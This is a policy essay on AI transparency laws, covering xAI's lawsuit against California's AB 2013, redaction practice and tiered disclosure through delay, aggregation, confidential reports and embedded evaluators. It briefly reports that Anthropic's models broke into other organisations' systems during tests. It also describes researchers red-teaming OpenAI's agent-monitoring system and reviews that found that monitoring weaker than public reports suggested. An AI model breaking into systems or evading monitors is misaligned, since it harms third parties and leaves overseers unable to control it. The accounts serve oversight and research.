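Judge Bernal refused xAI an injunction against California's AI training-transparency law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but courts require a company to describe its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field. PPC Land reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". xAI never said that it had a dataset nobody else used, that its collection was unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.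 Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal objecting to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI could reply that nobody can describe a secret in a public lawsuit without giving it away. But courts regularly let companies file such details under seal, and xAI's motion itself pointed out that judges in copyright cases had issued orders protecting AI training data. It could have told the judge in confidence which source it was afraid to name.

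Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI had predicted the difficulty in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). He explained that a company that has invented a clever rule for filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He thought it would be highly unusual for a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret.

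xAI also made a more modest argument, that the law interferes with its property so heavily that it amounts to a taking even if the state doesn't seize anything. Courts then weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the law and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. xAI said it began developing models in 2023, before legislators had proposed AB 2013, and that the law reaches back to systems released since 2022. Hattingh replied that California has long required disclosures about products such as cleaning fluids and cookware, and that nobody investing in a new industry could count on its staying unregulated. He saw more force in the complaint about older models, because a company can't choose to withdraw from a market it entered years ago.

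#### The free speech claim

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. The strength of that protection depends on which test a court applies, and that choice has wider consequences than any other part of the case.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
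| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early evidence |
| A relaxed test, from *Zauderer* (1985) | Broadly, that the disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

xAI relied on a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That court had applied strict scrutiny to a state law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. xAI also said that AB 2013 discriminates between viewpoints, because it exempts systems for security, aviation and defence, and because supporters had promoted it as a way of finding biased data.

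Bernal thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, which gets less First Amendment protection, because it gives customers facts they can use to choose between products. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. The phrase about biased data came from a labour federation's arguments for the bill, not from the statute or a legislator.

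Bernal was less sure whether the law went further than necessary. Consumer curiosity alone usually doesn't justify compelling speech, and later evidence might show that general summaries do little to help anyone make a decision. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but a company must show that it is likely to win to get an injunction.

Vaguer summaries harm xAI less, which weakens its trade secret claim. But they also help consumers less, which weakens California's reason for requiring them.

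Hattingh lists benefits that don't depend on ordinary customers reading the page. Dates can show where a model's knowledge is likely to be outdated. Researchers could use information about sources to judge whether someone might have planted harmful material in the data, or whether a model had already seen the questions in a published test. Most of these uses need more detail than the current summaries contain.

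#### The vagueness claim

A law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 never defines "dataset" or "data point" and that a "high-level" summary could mean 100 words or 100 pages. The law also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used to develop it, which xAI says is a much larger set. The law's list of twelve topics is not complete, so a company can't be sure when it has disclosed enough.

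Bernal noticed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He thought the twelve topics made the duty clear enough, even though the list was open-ended. He left the difference between training and development data for later because it needed more evidence.

The legislature chose the vague wording partly to protect companies' secrets. A more exact statute would have resolved xAI's vagueness complaint but strengthened its trade secret claim.

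#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bernal paused his own proceedings to wait for the result. In a brief filed in September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

California replied that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product and that xAI still hadn't identified a secret it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for the relaxed test, under which a state should easily be able to require accurate information about a commercial product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a brief on the same side with 28 scholars and organisations.

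*xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) reports that xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of the law, AB 2013, compare the summary it requires to an ingredient label. Coca-Cola's label protects the formula by listing the secret part only as "natural flavors". But American food labels also list ingredients in order of weight, and AB 2013 doesn't ask developers to rank their sources, so the summaries give customers less information than a soft drink label does.

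The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Her question concerns the weakest part of the state's case, since the statute's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for xAI during the lawsuit, but the court's reasoning could affect other disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, who fears a broad ruling on free speech. If strict scrutiny applied to AB 2013, companies could use the same argument against the safety disclosures in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. LawAI, which published Hattingh's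 analysis, adds that financial disclosure rules could be at risk too. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to the other laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies withhold trade secrets and the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing the sources of training data.

Rashkovich and others on California's side expect the state to win, but a recent decision suggests that the result may be mixed. In November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The judges could similarly accept AB 2013's list of topics but limit the state's power to ask for more.

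Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can help a company. xAI has published only a limited summary in almost a year under the law it challenged, and regulators may hesitate to demand more while an appeal is pending. In April 2026 it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). Rashkovich worries that repeated requests for injunctions could cause AI laws to be blocked and reinstated unpredictably.

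### Telling an honest redaction from a convenient one

Readers can't tell from the page whether a company redacted a passage to stop a thief or to avoid embarrassment, but the redaction is still some evidence of an embarrassing result, though not proof. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 developers each publish a safety report and 25 of them have an embarrassing result. If 60% of those 25 redact the relevant passage, and 20% of the other 75 redact the same passage for good security reasons, there are 15 redactions of each kind. A reader who sees a redaction should then raise her estimate that the company has an embarrassing result from one in four to one in two.

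A reader can better judge a company's claim that a test result is a trade secret by looking at what other companies publish. If several competitors report the same kind of result without apparent harm, the claim is hard to believe. The comparison works less well for claims that publishing a result would harm security, because a weakness in one company's monitoring may not exist at another.

Comparing one company's reports over time can also help show whether it redacts for security. A developer that does should remove the same kind of detail whether the result is good or bad. If it publishes its monitoring system's detection rate in three reports and removes the figure from the fourth, the most likely explanation is that the rate got worse. A company could avoid this check by never publishing the figure, so the check works best on companies that were once open.

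Bernal's objection to xAI's pleadings provides a useful standard for judging the reasons companies give for redactions. A convincing explanation would go beyond the label "trade secret" to identify the kind of information removed and apply RAND's tests, saying how an opponent could use it and why they couldn't easily find it elsewhere. A company can usually do this without revealing the secret. For example, it could say that it removed the number of failed logins that triggers an alert because an intruder could stay just below it. SB 53 requires companies to justify redactions but sets no such standard, so a company can still give a weak justification.

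Some redactions can be checked later, because a contract that a company once redacted may come out in full in a lawsuit. Researchers can then see whether the missing lines would have helped a rival or merely upset investors. The unredacted copies that SB 53 requires developers to keep could allow the same check if the Attorney General obtained them. That would come too late for a customer choosing a model today, but the prospect might make companies more careful about what they redact.

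Vague writing is much harder to test because it leaves no gap to question. The best clue is an answer that can't plausibly be complete, like Meta's list of nine magazine issues, but readers need outside knowledge to recognize that it is incomplete.

Honest companies have a reason to want their redactions checked. In the example of 100 developers, suppose an inspector who could read the originals deterred most of the convenient redactions, and only 5 of the 25 developers with something to hide still risked one. Of the 20 redactions left, 5 would be convenient. That is one in four, the same as the share of all developers with embarrassing results, so a redaction would no longer count against the company that made it.

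## Ways to give different readers different information

Tiered access means giving regulators, auditors and the public different amounts of the same information. Examples include letting an inspector read the original of a document while the public reads a redacted copy, and the reading rooms for chemical plants' worst-case scenarios. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that no single report can satisfy everyone, because investors want to know about a company's finances, governments about its effects on society, campaign groups about its effects on people, and researchers about safety.

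Tiered access can also keep information from readers who would misuse it. A developer or legislature can delay publishing a document, combine its figures with others, have an outsider check the redactions, send the document only to an authority, or let evaluators work inside the company.

### Delay

Delaying a disclosure gives all readers the same information, but later. It works best when the information becomes less useful to opponents faster than it does to the public, as with a weakness that the developer can fix before publication. This kind of delay hurts attackers most.

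In 2026 one employee each from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses in the system as of 21 July or earlier, and METR published an account on 22 October. A related item in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this. If the patches work, the account showed the public that the monitoring had been flawed but described weaknesses that attackers could no longer use.

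Delay can protect commercial secrets too. The American patent office, for example, waits 18 months before publishing an application. But AI products change so quickly that, after a long delay, a model might no longer be its company's best by the time its disclosure was published. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and two newer versions by mid-November. With a six-month delay, Fable 5's system card would still have been secret in early December, and users would not yet have read about the model's hidden limits on AI research.

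Watchdogs and customers therefore lose a lot from long delays. Copyright owners lose less, because American law usually gives them three years to sue. Even short delays matter when events move fast, and Anthropic's risk reports cover events only up to about a month before publication (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Delaying disclosure fails if the developer can't fix the problem, as with a dangerous ability in an open-weight model. It also fails if the developer can keep extending the delay to hide bad news. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure limits this second risk by setting a deadline in advance.

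### Aggregation

Aggregation means publishing totals or general patterns instead of facts about individual companies. California's yearly summary of AI incidents, which starts in 2027, will work this way and should show whether incidents are becoming more common.

Watchdogs and plaintiffs lose the most from an industry-wide summary, because they need a company to name or sue. Customers can't use it to choose a safer product either, and it puts much less pressure on any one company than the Toxics Release Inventory did by naming polluters.

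Rivals may learn more from a total than the public does, because they know their own figures. If five developers report 12 incidents in total and one of them reported seven, that developer knows the other four had five between them. If only two companies report, each can work out the other's exact figure. An agency could leave out totals that come from very few companies, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so it might have to leave out most of the useful totals.

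Aggregation also fails when an incident is already famous. If the summary describes an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, readers will guess who was responsible.

### Redaction checked by an outsider

SB 53 doesn't require an outside check on redactions, but Anthropic has voluntarily let METR read some of its reports in full. In a pilot, METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. METR also read the five passages of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the public couldn't read, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

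The outsider can't publish the missing passages, but it can say whether they affect the report's conclusions. In October 2026, for example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

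The reviewers also said that examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the examples are still secret. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and it did neither, even though this statement was unflattering.

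The public and private versions of the same risk report also differ on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

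In both cases the full text was less reassuring than the public one. But reviewers are more likely to mention redactions that matter, so these two cases don't show that most redactions make the company look better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

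Checked redaction withholds the most from rivals, because technical details stay secret while the public still gets a reviewer's judgement about them. The public can't check that judgement, though. Checked redaction fails if the reviewer is incompetent, depends too much on the company, or isn't allowed to reveal that important evidence is missing. METR has negotiated the right to say whether a company redacted its reviews and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

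### Confidential reports to an authority

Confidential reports, such as SB 53's incident reports, give officials the facts soon after an event and withhold them from other readers. Attackers lose the most from this because they can't learn about a danger before defenders have prepared for it.

#### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a confidential channel for dangerous abilities, based loosely on the way researchers report software flaws. A dual-use capability, in their definition, is a high level of performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. They took the definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave three examples:

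- making it much easier for non-experts to develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws
- evading human control through deception

They also suggested adding skill at manipulating people and the ability to plan and act independently over long periods.

The process would have four steps:

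1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. Some finders would have a legal duty to report it, and others could volunteer.
2. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, which acts as a clearing house.
3. The coordinator passes important reports to defenders, who include government agencies, AI companies and other businesses.
4. The defenders analyse the danger and prepare before the public learns about it.

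Governments could use the warning to protect vulnerable infrastructure and write new policies. AI companies could use it to reduce the immediate risk and work on longer-term countermeasures. Companies that rent out computing power could tighten security, keep records and help enforce the rules.

O'Brien and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and the developer use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to a free biological design tool make it better at designing pathogens. The government can't recall the tool, but it can track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

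The proposal responds to four gaps. Tests for dangerous abilities were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which abilities mattered. People who found something dangerous had reasons not to tell the government. The federal reporting system of the time made it hard for agencies to use what they received. No agency was clearly responsible for new risks such as deceptive models. O'Brien and colleagues left the problem of testing to others and made seven recommendations on the rest:

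1. Congress should appoint a coordinator within the government, strengthen reporting duties and make it legally clear how outsiders can report.
2. The President or Congress should choose agencies to lead working groups of defenders.
3. Congress should fund the US AI Safety Institute to help other agencies test models.
4. A standards body or an independent organisation should develop a common language for describing reports and ranking their urgency.
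5. Developers should publish clear procedures for independent researchers to report dangerous abilities.
6. Developers should prepare response plans and build relationships with defenders.
7. Developers should help the working groups identify abilities that would be useful for defence.

The process depends on defenders using the extra time well. A developer can rarely remove a dangerous ability from a model, so defenders have to strengthen everything the model might attack. This is possible for software, but protecting people against diseases takes much longer.

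Another weakness is that existing definitions are too vague, according to many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed. Companies afraid of punishment might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might stay silent because they can't tell whether the law protects their reports.

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, which only its partners could use. But Anthropic published the system card immediately, so attackers learned what the model could do at the same time as most defenders. Under the 2024 proposal, the public would have learned later. That would have given defenders a longer lead, but outside specialists couldn't have checked Anthropic's claims in the meantime.

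#### Federal proposals in 2026

The federal government has less to build on than it did in 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under his June 2026 order, early access to models is voluntary.

In late 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework would give the federal government a closer view of this use of AI, which California covers only in part, through developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

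Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, which then leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would override significant parts of state law, and he doubted that it would clearly be better than passing nothing. Any federal law that replaced public documents with confidential filings would leave watchdogs worse off, even if regulators learned more.

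Congress still depends largely on companies and invited witnesses for its information. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR itself gets much of its information through agreements with the companies.

#### The costs of secrecy

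Collecting confidential reports in one place makes that place a target for theft. A coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose would hold evidence of the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models, before defenders were ready for them. METR, which holds similar secrets, reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and that staff discuss unreleased models only by codename. A government office collecting reports from every developer would be a more valuable target. The government might also use the reports for its own attacks, as critics fear China does with the software flaws that companies report to it.

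Secrecy also makes it harder to detect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Outsiders can't compare what a company told the agency with what the agency did about it. California took the position that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet its reporting threshold, and critics could dispute this because OpenAI had disclosed the attack publicly. If the state had learned of the attack only from a confidential report and done nothing, outsiders wouldn't have known that it had decided not to act.

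Finally, watchdogs need access to disclosures to check them. If OpenAI had sent its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex only to state officials, the Midas Project could not have made its case. Officials could have compared the card with the framework themselves, but they took no visible action even after the group had done it for them.

### Inspection by independent evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can look at its secrets and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people and some, such as information on computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The team's six members use company equipment and internal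 tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it went further and announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A short delay is reasonable when an assessor has found a weakness that OpenAI can fix, but harder to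 justify when the finding would only embarrass the company just before a product launch.

#### What inspection has revealed

A company can find problems while preparing for an inspection. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

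A study of how fast Anthropic's research is advancing shows that inspectors can learn a lot about a company but may be able to publish little of it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

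METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR had to leave out, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

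Anthropic's explanation is believable, because a competitor could use those details to choose its own research projects. But the same details would help the public judge whether AI is beginning to automate AI research. METR was at least able to publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

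Rivals and attackers therefore lose the most from inspection. Plaintiffs gain little from it, because an evaluator's conclusion may support a complaint but the evidence stays inside the company. A court could order the evaluator to hand over its records, but plaintiffs would usually need to reach discovery first.

#### How independent the inspectors are

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any powers METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

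The point about powers is stronger, because a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other research before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR has still published criticisms of Anthropic, but it hasn't yet had to say publicly that a company should stop a major release.

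A separate problem is who pays the evaluators. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no money for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

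#### Testing without sharing secrets

Google and the auditing organisation AVERI tried a method in which neither side has to reveal its secrets. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini model without access to its weights, using questions that Google never saw. Hardware checks helped assure each side that its secrets were safe, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

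This design keeps the test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass, and keeps the model's weights from the evaluator. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe Gemini was. Both sides still had to trust parts of the system that Google controlled.

### What each reader gets

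The entries in this table are judgements based on the AI cases and older disclosure regimes. They assume the company follows the rules and nothing leaks.

| Tool | Rivals | Watchdogs and plaintiffs | Attackers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The full document, after some of its commercial value has gone | The full document, often too late to influence a release but usually in time to sue | Weaknesses that the developer has had time to fix | The full document, late unless the law gives them an early copy |
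| Aggregation | Industry totals, from which they can subtract their own figures | Trends, but no company to name or sue | Little that helps them choose a target | Each company's figures if they compile the totals, otherwise only the totals |
| Redaction checked by an outsider | The public text without the technical secrets | The public text and an opinion on whether the gaps matter | The public text without details of the defences | The original, if they have the power to demand it |
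| Confidential reports to an authority | Nothing | Nothing, or an anonymised summary | Nothing | The company's account, soon after the event |
| Inspection by independent evaluators | Conclusions and a few technical hints | Conclusions and criticisms, with little of the evidence | A general idea of where defences are weak | The published findings, and the evidence only if the law or the agreement allows it |
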